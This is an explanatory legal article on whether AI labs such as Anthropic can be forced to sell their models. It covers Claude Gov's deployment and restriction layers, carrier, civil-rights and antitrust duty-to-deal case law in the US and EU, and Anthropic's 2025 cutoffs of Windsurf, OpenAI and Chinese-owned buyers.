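# Can an AI lab be required to sell its models? Anthropic, vendor choice and the limits on it

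## What a lab sells, and its ordinary freedom to refuse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, called AI labs, develop these models and sell access to them. They decide whom to supply, on what terms, and which capabilities to leave out. Most of the disputes that arose over these decisions in 2025 and 2026 centered on Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The question of whether the law can make a company sell to someone it would rather not serve is much older than AI.

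In the United States, an AI lab can normally refuse to sell its models, because a private business may choose its customers and its products. The exceptions are specific. They include some antitrust and civil rights rules, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of others. Anyone who wants to force a sale has to find a rule that covers the particular seller, buyer and product. Some industries have a general legal duty to serve anyone who asks on reasonable terms, but Congress has not imposed one on AI labs.

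Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation gives it an unusual reason to use its freedom to refuse sales. It told prospective shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives its directors some protection when they turn down revenue, but not against an outsider with a valid legal claim, since a corporate charter cannot override a statute that compels a sale.

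### What the customer gets

A lab's model usually runs on computers that the lab or a cloud company controls. Customers send it prompts and get back answers or finished work, but most never receive a copy of the model. The simplest route is the lab's own app or programming interface, where the lab deals with the customer directly and can close the account. A customer can also go through a cloud company, which offers the model alongside its other services. Other firms build the model into their own products. American defense contractors do this with Claude, so a government office can come to depend on Claude without signing anything with Anthropic.

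A lab can also make a special version for one class of buyer, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, which it announced in June 2025. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that access is limited to people who work in classified environments. It also says that the models better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages important to national security work, and cybersecurity data, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could operate at the top secret level.

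Anthropic runs the public Claude service itself, but it hands the Claude Gov model over to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) or its contractor to run. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. One of these partners is the software company Palantir, which, Anthropic said, had integrated Claude into work on classified networks.

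Which version of a model a buyer gets can matter a great deal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The problem was that the product's restrictions did not suit the agency's work, not that Anthropic had declined to sell to it.

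### Three layers of restriction

Those restrictions can be in three places, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in an August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the lawsuit that followed the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Most of the technical account comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's own executives. The government had a strong incentive to contradict them but offered no evidence against them, so the source of the account is not a reason for caution.

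The deepest layer is training, which Anthropic uses to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. In the process, a model can learn to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the model, so they stay with it wherever it is deployed.

Safeguards are technical measures that run outside the model while people use it. On commercial Claude, they can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and they sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behavior.

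The usage policy is a contract that lists things the customer agrees not to do with the model, whether or not the model would do them. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions the Pentagon and Anthropic later fell out over.

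Who can change each layer depends on where the model runs. On its own service, a lab can replace the model, adjust a safeguard or close an account at any time, subject to its contracts. It can also rewrite its standard terms, though existing customers may have contractual protection.

Anthropic loses most of that control on the Pentagon's systems. The district court found that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so to change what training put into it, the company has to train a replacement. The Pentagon decides whether and when to install the new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers first test it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run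 or supervise the tests.

The safeguard on Claude Gov gives Anthropic no more leverage, because the company cannot change the deployed system to block uses it now only monitors. That leaves the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means or see the Pentagon's prompts. Changing the policy requires a new agreement between the parties. If a user broke it, Anthropic would first have to find out, and could then complain, sue or decline to supply the next model.

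A lab has the most power to withhold a model before delivering it. A demand for a model "without restrictions" is ambiguous, because the buyer may object to a clause in the usage policy or to a refusal trained into the model. The lab can give up the promise in a policy clause without changing the model. Removing a trained refusal may require the lab's engineers to make a product that doesn't exist yet, and a law that can compel the sale of an existing product does not obviously compel the creation of a new one.

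### The seller's freedom and the buyer's

The classic statement of a seller's right to refuse comes from *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Federal prosecutors had charged Colgate, a soap maker, under the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890, with combining with its dealers to keep resale prices up. Colgate sent out price lists and warned that it would not supply dealers who undercut them. It asked for information about offenders, put their names on "suspended lists", and refused to sell to those who would not promise to keep to its prices. The trial court threw out the indictment and the Supreme Court affirmed. The justices held that, if a private trader has no purpose of creating or keeping a monopoly, the Act leaves him free to use "his own independent discretion" in choosing his customers, and to tell them beforehand what would make him stop supplying them.

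A lab that publishes a list of the customers it will not serve does something very similar. But *Colgate* is narrower than people sometimes suggest, for three reasons.

The Court's reservation about monopoly leaves room for antitrust claims against a dominant seller. The Court was also speaking of an "entirely private business", and railways and telephone companies, for instance, have long been subject to other rules.

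The third reason concerns agreements. The justices accepted the trial court's reading of the indictment, under which Colgate's dealers had not bound themselves to anything. They could resell at any price they liked and risk Colgate refusing to supply them. In 1920, in *United States v. A. Schrader's Son*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted a manufacturer who merely stops dealing with price-cutters with one who signs up its customers to fixed prices. The Court no longer treats every such price agreement as automatically illegal, but the contrast still matters. A lab can decide on its own not to sell, but a usage policy is an agreement, and if its terms restrained competition, *Colgate* alone would not protect them. A ban on using a model for surveillance is, however, very different from price-fixing.

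The Court was interpreting a statute, and it held only that the Sherman Act does not take away a freedom that traders already had. The ruling does not prevent a legislature from taking that freedom away, and Congress can impose a duty to serve on an industry if it stays within constitutional limits.

The government has a matching freedom when it buys. The leading case is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.*, from 1940. A 1936 statute required companies with federal supply contracts worth more than $10,000 to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality, as the Secretary of Labor determined it. For the steel industry, the Labor Department divided the country into just six localities. Seven steel producers, whose lowest wages ran from 53 to about 56 cents an hour, faced a minimum of just over 62 cents. They argued that a region covering Ohio, New York and all of New England could not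 be a "locality", and they persuaded an appeals court to block the minimum for the entire industry.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the companies had no legal right at stake. It therefore did not decide whether the department had read the word correctly. The Court said that the government, "[l]ike private individuals and businesses", may decide whom it deals with and on what terms it buys. Congress had written the wage rule as an instruction to its own purchasing agents. If they misread it, they answered to the government, and a disappointed seller could not sue.

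The 1940 opinion called this power "unrestricted", which is too strong today because statutes protect contractors from arbitrary exclusion and the First Amendment limits the government's ability to drop a contractor over its speech. When the government acts as a buyer, courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's practical interests, a test more favorable to the government than the one they apply when it regulates the public. But the core of *Perkins*, the government's freedom to choose its suppliers, survives. The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but still said that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

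Together, the two cases mean that if a lab and an agency cannot agree on terms, neither is normally required to make a deal, and the agency can look for another vendor.

### Ordering, conditioning, punishing, forbidding

People arguing about labs and the state tend to conflate four possible government actions. These actions rest on different legal powers, and the lab has different ways to avoid each one.

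Officials need legal authority to make a company sell its goods, however important the goods are. They would need it, for example, to require a steel mill to accept an army order for armor plate and fill it before its civilian orders. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act provides such authority for some orders. How far it would apply to an AI model is a separate question.

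The wage rule in *Perkins* shows how the government can make a purchase conditional. A steel company that disliked the rule could go on paying 53 cents and sell to everyone except the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Contract Labor Standards Statutes* states that laws of this type apply to private firms only when they do contract work for the government. A contract term that lets an agency use a model for any lawful purpose works the same way, because the lab can decline it and lose the business. That may hurt the lab badly if the agency is a large customer, but the agency has not ordered it to sell.

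**Punishing a refusal.** If a bootmaker rejects the army's terms, the army may buy its boots from somebody else. But if it also tells every company that supplies the army to stop buying from the bootmaker, even for their own warehouse staff, it has gone beyond choosing a supplier. The district court distinguished contractual power, such as ending a contract or declining to award one, from sovereign power, which extends to other people's dealings. The difference can be hard to see from outside. The court noted that an agency with wide discretion over its contractors could enforce a boycott by quietly not renewing their contracts, and each decision would look like ordinary purchasing.

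**Forbidding a sale** means the state blocks a sale that both the lab and the customer want. Under export controls, for example, a manufacturer cannot ship certain goods to a willing buyer abroad without a license. *Colgate* doesn't help that manufacturer, because it describes a freedom to refuse a sale. A company with billions in sales may have as much to fear from a ban as from an order to sell. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation.

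## Older duties to serve: carriers, civil rights law and antitrust (to early 2025)

English judges required some trades to serve all comers centuries before antitrust statutes existed. An innkeeper with a free room had to take in a traveler who could pay, and a carrier with space on the wagon had to take the goods. Anyone they turned away without good reason could sue. American courts inherited these rules, and legislatures later added two other grounds for overriding a refusal, the seller's reason for it (civil rights law) and its effect on competition (antitrust law).

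### Carriers and utilities

Lawyers usually explain the innkeeper's old duty to serve in one of two ways. The first is "holding out", meaning that the innkeeper had invited the public in by hanging out a sign and so could not choose among the people who came. The second is monopoly, since a traveler at nightfall had nowhere else to go. Monopoly can't be the whole explanation, because an innkeeper in a town full of inns owed the same duty. But it became the main justification once states began to regulate much bigger businesses.

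*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) concerned grain storage in Chicago, where nine firms controlled the fourteen elevators that held western grain on its way east and agreed on what to charge. An 1871 Illinois law capped the price at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and required the elevators to accept grain from anyone, without discrimination. Ira Munn and George Scott ignored the cap and the law's licensing rule, and a court fined them $100. They argued that the state was depriving them of property without due process.

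The Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Waite relied on an idea from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. The grain trade of several states had to pass through these elevators, so the state could control their prices. Justice Field dissented, arguing that the public has an interest in nearly every business and that, by this reasoning, a legislature could fix the price of anything.

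Field was more or less right about where the doctrine was heading. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk, the Court stopped trying to define which businesses were affected with a public interest and let legislatures regulate any business, within reason. In *Munn*, the Court only upheld a statute that Illinois had passed. It did not hold that an important business automatically becomes a public utility, though people sometimes cite it that way.

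Most modern duties of this kind also come from statutes. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 barred railroads from discriminating unjustly among shippers. The Communications Act of 1934 requires a telephone company, as a common carrier, to provide service on reasonable request and without unreasonable discrimination. Such statutes usually give a regulator some power over prices, since a seller could otherwise evade the duty by charging more than buyers would pay.

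The 1934 Act defines a common carrier circularly, as anyone engaged "as a common carrier for hire", so courts have gone back to the test of holding out. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruling on mobile radio systems, asked whether the operators would offer their service indifferently to all the customers they could serve. The service could be specialized and wanted by few people, but a business was not a common carrier if its practice was to make "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal". A lab does some of each, with an open sign-up page for most customers and negotiated contracts for the largest.

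Even a business that looks like a carrier may fall outside the Communications Act's common-carrier rules. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission classified broadband providers as common carriers, but on January 2, 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that decision aside. It held that broadband providers offer an "information service", which the Act does not treat as common carriage. The Act defines that term as a capability for, among other things, generating, transforming and retrieving information by telecommunications. A company that sells answers from a model fits this definition more easily than a broadband provider, which mostly moves other people's data.

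Congress could write a new statute for AI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) suggests that the makers of the most advanced models may need utility-style regulation, including equal access rights. A 1925 Supreme Court ruling is a constitutional obstacle, though its strength today is doubtful. The Court stopped Michigan from making a common carrier of a trucker named Duke, who hauled car bodies from Detroit to Toledo under a few private contracts. It said that a state could not turn a private carrier into a public one simply by passing a law. Duke had never offered to serve the public, so the precedent offers little protection to a business that has.

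### Refusals based on who the buyer is

A carrier's duty to serve protects nearly every customer, whatever the reason for the refusal, while civil rights law bars refusals only for certain reasons. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars hotels, restaurants, gas stations, theaters and similar places from turning people away because of their race, color, religion or national origin. It does not mention sex, and it does not cover most companies that sell to other companies.

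Section 1981, an older statute that began as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, matters more for commercial contracts. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that white citizens have. It binds private sellers and applies to software licenses as much as to leases. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that it covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not discrimination based solely on the country someone comes from.

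Such a claim is hard to prove, as a dispute over cable television showed. Entertainment Studios, a company owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen, spent years asking Comcast to carry its channels. Comcast refused, citing weak demand, limited bandwidth and a preference for news and sports. Entertainment Studios sued, and an appeals court let the case go ahead on the theory that race need only have played some role in the decision. In *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held instead that the plaintiff must show that Comcast would have made the deal but for race. A seller with a real business reason will usually defeat such a claim, even if someone in the company was also prejudiced.

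State laws can go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and the traits it protects include sex, disability, sexual orientation, citizenship and immigration status. The District of Columbia adds political affiliation. But these laws still mostly list personal characteristics. California's highest court held in 1991 that a landlord could require a minimum income, because the Act prohibits discrimination based on traits like those it names, not every policy that excludes someone.

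This is why a seller can usually refuse a whole line of business. A trade is something a person does, and few legislatures have put it on the list. The point is not fully settled in California. The payments company Square barred bankruptcy lawyers from its service in its terms of use, and one of them, Robert White, sued. The state's highest court held in 2019 that White could sue without first signing up, but it did not decide whether the Act protects occupations.

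Intended use resembles the protected traits even less. A rule that no customer may use a product for surveillance applies to customers of every race and religion. The rule could be challenged if it were a pretext for discrimination. Justice Scalia wrote in 1993 that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". Likewise, a seller who banned customers from using its products to prepare kosher food could not defend the ban as a neutral rule about use.

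A seller that refuses any company controlled from a particular country is likewise acting on corporate control, which is not a protected trait. Refusing an American firm because its founders had Chinese ancestry, however, would be race discrimination under Section 1981. A government department has no race or religion for a seller to discriminate against.

### Otter Tail, Aspen and Trinko

Antitrust law can help a company that no civil rights statute protects, but normally only if it competes with the seller. The freedom that *Colgate* described had an exception for monopoly, which the Supreme Court applied within a decade. In 1927, according to a Justice Department history of these cases, the Court let a jury decide whether Kodak was illegally protecting a monopoly. Kodak had opened its own shops and stopped selling to independent retailers at the usual dealers' discount.

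The best-known early order to supply a competitor came in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail sold electricity to homes and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. It served each town under a franchise of ten to twenty years, and a town could support only one set of distribution lines. When their franchises ran out, a few towns voted to set up their own systems. They still needed wholesale power, which could reach some of them only over Otter Tail's lines. Otter Tail refused to sell them power or to carry ("wheel") power they had bought elsewhere.

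The U.S. Supreme Court held that Otter Tail, a power company, had used its monopoly to shut out competition, and upheld an order requiring it to sell power and carry other suppliers' power over its lines. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, had built its own generating plant and eventually got a federal order connecting it to the network. Hankinson, North Dakota, had given up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise. Otter Tail had warned that more and more towns would leave if it lost the case. The justices answered that under the Sherman Act, a company is expected to protect itself with better service and lower costs.

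The vote was four to three, and the two sides disagreed about what to infer from Congress's decision in the 1930s to drop a clause that would have made every electric utility carry power for anyone on reasonable request. The majority concluded that Congress had left the industry to voluntary dealing, where antitrust law applied. Justice Stewart, in dissent, concluded that Congress had decided against common carrier duties for companies like Otter Tail and that judges were now imposing them anyway.

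*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) was a dispute between two ski companies, with no regulator or utility network involved. Ski Co. owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller rival, Highlands, owned the fourth. In nearly every season since 1962, skiers had been able to buy a six-day ticket for all the mountains, and the owners split the revenue according to where people skied. Highlands' share in the four seasons to 1977 was between 13.2% and 18.5%. Ski Co. then insisted on a fixed percentage. Highlands accepted 15% for one season, and for the next Ski Co. offered 12.5%. One of Ski Co.'s directors later told a Highlands official that he had advocated making "an offer that [it] could not accept".

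Highlands turned the offer down and the joint ticket ended. Highlands tried to recreate it by buying Ski Co.'s daily lift tickets, but Ski Co. would not sell them even at full retail price. Highlands then gave its customers vouchers backed by money in a local bank, but Ski Co. refused those too. Over four years, Highlands' share of the Aspen market fell from 20.5% to 11%. A jury awarded it $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled under the antitrust statute.

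The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed without dissent. Ski Co. no longer disputed that it had monopoly power. The jury had been told, without objection from Ski Co., that a refusal was lawful if there were "valid business reasons" for it, and had evidently found none. The justices stressed that Ski Co. had ended an arrangement that skiers plainly liked and that began when the mountains had three independent owners, which went further than declining a novel proposal from a rival.

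*Verizon Communications v. Trinko* (2004) limited plaintiffs' ability to rely on *Aspen*. A 1996 statute required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to let competitors use parts of its network at cost-based prices. In late 1999 Verizon failed to fill many of the competitors' orders. Regulators investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and became liable to its rivals for $10 million. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those rivals, then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

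The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim and called *Aspen* a case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Ski Co. had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement and had refused to sell to its rival even at retail price, which suggested that it was giving up short-term profit to weaken that rival. Verizon had never voluntarily dealt with its competitors, so the Court could infer nothing about its motives from its reluctance to do so.

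The Court also noted that Ski Co. already sold lift tickets to the public and Otter Tail already carried power for other customers. But the network elements that Verizon's rivals wanted existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon", and the company had to design new systems to provide them. This distinction matters for any buyer who asks for something the seller has never put on the market.

Five years later, in a case about wholesale internet lines, the U.S. Supreme Court added that a company with no antitrust duty to deal with its competitors also has no duty to offer them favorable terms, including a better price.

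### What a plaintiff has to prove

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, interpreted these cases in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Its reading binds the federal trial courts where most of the big American labs are based. Qualcomm made modem chips and held patents essential to mobile phones. It licensed the patents to phone makers but not to rival chip makers. A trial judge held that antitrust law required it to license the rivals too. The Ninth Circuit reversed, and by then even the Federal Trade Commission, which had brought the case, had conceded that the judge was wrong on this point.

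The court treated *Aspen* as the single exception to a general rule that there is no antitrust duty to deal. For the exception to apply, three things must be true:

1. The seller ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing on its own initiative. The only evidence against Qualcomm was a lawyer's email from 1999, seven years before the company gained monopoly power in the chip market.
2. The only conceivable purpose was to give up short-term benefits for higher profits later, once competition was gone. Qualcomm had found licensing phone makers "far more lucrative", both immediately and in the long run, so it was giving nothing up.
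3. The seller refused the rival a product that it already sold to similar customers. Qualcomm treated all the rival chip makers alike, and it let them use the patents without paying.

The second condition, "only conceivable purpose", is the hardest to meet, because a seller can defeat it with one plausible business reason, and most sellers can find one. It is also hard to see how *Otter Tail* fits with the Ninth Circuit's single exception. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Otter Tail*, and *Trinko* discussed it alongside *Aspen* as a case in which the refusal was illegal.

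The legal scholar Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, found that most other appeals courts now require proof of a short-term sacrifice of profit, and typically proof that the defendant ended earlier dealings with the rival. A few ask more broadly whether the refusal would make economic sense if it didn't exclude anyone. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, admitted in a 2013 case that a company can exclude a rival without sacrificing any profit. He still required proof of a sacrifice because he thought that if the rule had to err, it should err "on the side of firm independence".

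Some requirements apply everywhere. The seller must have monopoly power, and the rival must have no reasonable alternative source. As Hovenkamp notes, the buyer must also be an actual or potential competitor of the seller. An ordinary customer, such as an army buying boots, therefore cannot bring this kind of claim.

Antitrust law gives a seller much less protection when it refuses to sell to customers because they also buy from a rival than when it simply refuses to sell. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper refused to run advertisements for local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court found an illegal attempt to monopolize, because the newspaper was using its refusals to keep customers away from a rival.

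Plaintiffs have often tried to get around these requirements with the essential facilities theory, under which a monopolist must share something that competitors need and cannot reasonably build themselves, such as a bridge or a local telephone network. Lower courts most often use a test from a 1983 case against AT&T, which requires the plaintiff to show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot practically duplicate it, that the monopolist denied access, and that sharing was feasible.

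The Supreme Court has decided several cases in which it could have adopted the essential facilities doctrine, each time on other grounds. In *Aspen*, the appeals court had relied partly on the doctrine, but the justices affirmed on the evidence of Ski Co.'s motives. In *Trinko*, the Court said that it had "never recognized such a doctrine." It saw no need to recognize or repudiate it, because the doctrine requires that access be unavailable and regulators could already order Verizon to provide access.

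A deeper reason for the reluctance is that the doctrine bases the duty to share on how useful the facility is, and the more useful an invention is, the harder it is for competitors to do without. Taken literally, the doctrine would put the heaviest duty on whoever had built the best product. The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, in an article that *Trinko* cites, called essential facilities "an epithet in need of limiting principles". The Congressional Research Service, in *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*, wrote that *Trinko* had put the doctrine's survival in question. Plaintiffs still plead it, but in most courts the feasibility requirement now amounts to asking whether the seller had a valid business reason, which is the same question plaintiffs would face without the doctrine.

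### Should courts force a sale at all?

In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for caution about forcing a company to share with its rivals. A company that must share what it builds has less reason to build it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. Judges would have to act as "central planners" and set prices, quantities and other terms, which they do badly. Making competitors negotiate with one another may also help them collude. Defense lawyers still use these arguments. Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey (2026), in *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions*, warn that a looser rule would draw courts into central planning.

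Hovenkamp accepts the concern about investment but argues that it applies to only some of the cases. Suppose a company spends heavily on satellites that bring internet service to remote areas where nobody else offers it. A rival that wants to use the satellites to sell its own internet service is asking for a share of what the company invested in. Hovenkamp calls refusing this request a primary refusal. If the company also sells an internet telephone service and blocks every competing telephone service from its network, that is a secondary refusal. These rivals built their own products and only need to reach customers. If a court ordered the company to let them through, it would keep its monopoly on satellite internet and lose only the chance to extend it to telephone calls.

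On this view, *Trinko* involved a primary refusal, because Verizon's rivals wanted to sell local telephone service over Verizon's network. Microsoft made a secondary refusal when it withheld Windows programming interfaces from the maker of WordPerfect, which competed with Microsoft Word. Courts apply the same test to both kinds of refusal.

Hovenkamp thinks the test is badly designed even for primary refusals, because the refusals that do most to protect a monopoly are the least likely to meet the test's conditions for liability. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and selling access to a rival would create competition that cut their combined profits to $80 million. Even if the rival handed over all its profits, the monopolist would be worse off. It therefore sacrifices nothing by refusing, even though its sole purpose is to keep the rival out. It also has no earlier course of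 dealing to end, because it would never have started one.

Hovenkamp would still presume primary refusals lawful whatever the motive, unless some other body of law, such as patent law or a regulatory statute, gave the rival a right to access. A patent holder also keeps rivals out on purpose, and the law allows it to reward invention. Under this proposal, courts would treat secondary refusals like tying, where a seller makes customers take a second product to get the first, and would ask whether the refusal closed off a significant part of the second market.

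Two cases about repair services are a good argument for the change. Kodak sold spare parts for its copiers only to customers who also bought its repair service, and refused to supply independent repair firms. In 1992 the Supreme Court let those firms sue for tying. In a 1994 case, another manufacturer, Triad, also refused to supply independent repairers, but it didn't sell parts directly to customers either. The tying claim failed because there was no sale to which Triad could attach a condition. Yet customers in both cases had to use the manufacturer's own repair service.

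Hovenkamp answers the worry about judges setting prices by arguing that a court can order a seller to give a rival the same terms it has already set for other customers. This works well for something like an app store listing, but less well when the seller can formally comply and still give the rival slow or unreliable service, as Verizon's competitors said it did. The regulators in that dispute had to set new performance measurements and reporting requirements. Hovenkamp concedes that if the seller has never supplied anyone, a court would have to invent the whole agreement and may be right not to try.

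The investment argument still has some force in secondary cases. As Hovenkamp acknowledges, a company earns less from its main product if it cannot use that product to win the next market. That could reduce investment at the margin. The reply is that antitrust law always costs monopolists money, and that the makers of the second product also need a reason to invest. That seems right, but which effect is larger in a particular industry is an empirical question.

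A more practical problem with current law is that a cautious lawyer might well advise a dominant company never to start selling to its rivals. A company that sold to them for years and then stopped is exposed to this kind of claim, while one that has never sold to them is almost safe from it.

### Bronner and Android Auto

The European Union's counterpart to the American doctrine is usually called "refusal to supply", as CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023) explains. It comes under Article 102 of the EU's main economic treaty, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Unlike the U.S. Supreme Court, the EU's Court of Justice has laid down a test for it.

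The test comes from *Bronner* (1998), a dispute between Austrian newspapers. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had under 4% of the country's daily circulation. The much larger Mediaprint group ran the only nationwide early-morning home-delivery scheme for newspapers, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it. The Court said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, it had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

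Bronner could not show that home delivery was indispensable, because *Der Standard* could also be distributed by post or through shops and kiosks, even if those were worse. Few companies can meet the standard for indispensability. Bronner would have had to show that a second delivery scheme would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's, not just that *Der Standard* was too small to afford its own.

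The Court relaxed it on February 25, 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. The energy company Enel X had an app that helped drivers find and book charging stations for electric cars. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google declined, saying at first that the system accepted only media and messaging apps, apart from Google's own navigation apps. It later cited security and the resources needed to build a template for the new type of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million in 2021, and the Italian court hearing the appeal asked the Court of Justice whether the *Bronner* conditions applied.

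The Court answered that a company need not show that access is indispensable if the dominant firm developed its platform with a view to letting other businesses use it. The *Bronner* indispensability test applies when a firm built something solely for its own business. Google had opened Android Auto to outside developers, so ordering it to admit one more would not defeat the purpose of its investment. A refusal could be an abuse even if Enel X could do business without Android Auto, provided that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal could harm competition. Enel X and its competitors had stayed in the market and grown, but that did not by itself prove that competition was unharmed.

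This goes well beyond American law. Under *Trinko*, a plaintiff's case is weaker if the seller would have to design something new. Under the 2025 judgment, the lack of a suitable template justifies a refusal only if building one is technically impossible, or if admitting the app would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise the dominant firm may have to develop the template within a reasonable time, and it can charge an appropriate price for the work. An interface that a lab offers outside developers for its models is more like Android Auto than Mediaprint's delivery rounds, but a European claimant would still have to prove that the lab was dominant.

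## Labs cut off rivals and Chinese-owned buyers (2025)

The cases about ski lifts and telephone networks became relevant to AI labs in June 2025, when Anthropic cut off a customer that also competed with it. By September, Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI, its largest rival, and barred all majority Chinese-owned companies.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and the ownership rule

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several labs' models. In 2025 it was paying Anthropic for Claude and recommending Claude to its users, while competing with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Anthropic then ended nearly all direct supply of its Claude 3.x models to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf wrote the statement before Cognition, another maker of coding tools, acquired the company.

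Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough to meet demand. It withdrew direct access to Claude from free and trial users, who could still use the models by connecting their own Anthropic account to Windsurf. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also didn't get direct access to the newer Claude 4 models at launch, although Cursor, Devin and other coding tools did.

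Days before Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that this was the main reason for the cutoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Van Klinken pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone knew.

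OpenAI never completed the purchase. Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in mid-July, and by July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's account, because Anthropic was evidently willing to supply Windsurf once OpenAI was no longer buying it.

Anthropic then cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, a move announced on August 1. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch, and had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models at coding, writing and safety. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that such testing was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking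 and safety evaluations. OpenAI lost a coding tool and a point of comparison, but the effect was modest because it had its own models to sell.

The disagreement was about what counts as building a competing product. If a test shows where GPT-5 is worse than Claude, OpenAI can use the results to improve GPT-5, and outsiders can use them to judge which model is safer. The wording of Anthropic's exception separates these purposes, but the engineers running the tests may have both in mind.

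The third refusal was based on who owned the buyer, not on anything the buyer had done. Anthropic already declined to sell in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but companies from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any business whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. For example, a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Beijing company can no longer be a customer. The announcement included no transition period. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could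 affect.

Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies mainly because Chinese law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to improve their own models.

### Terms against building a competitor

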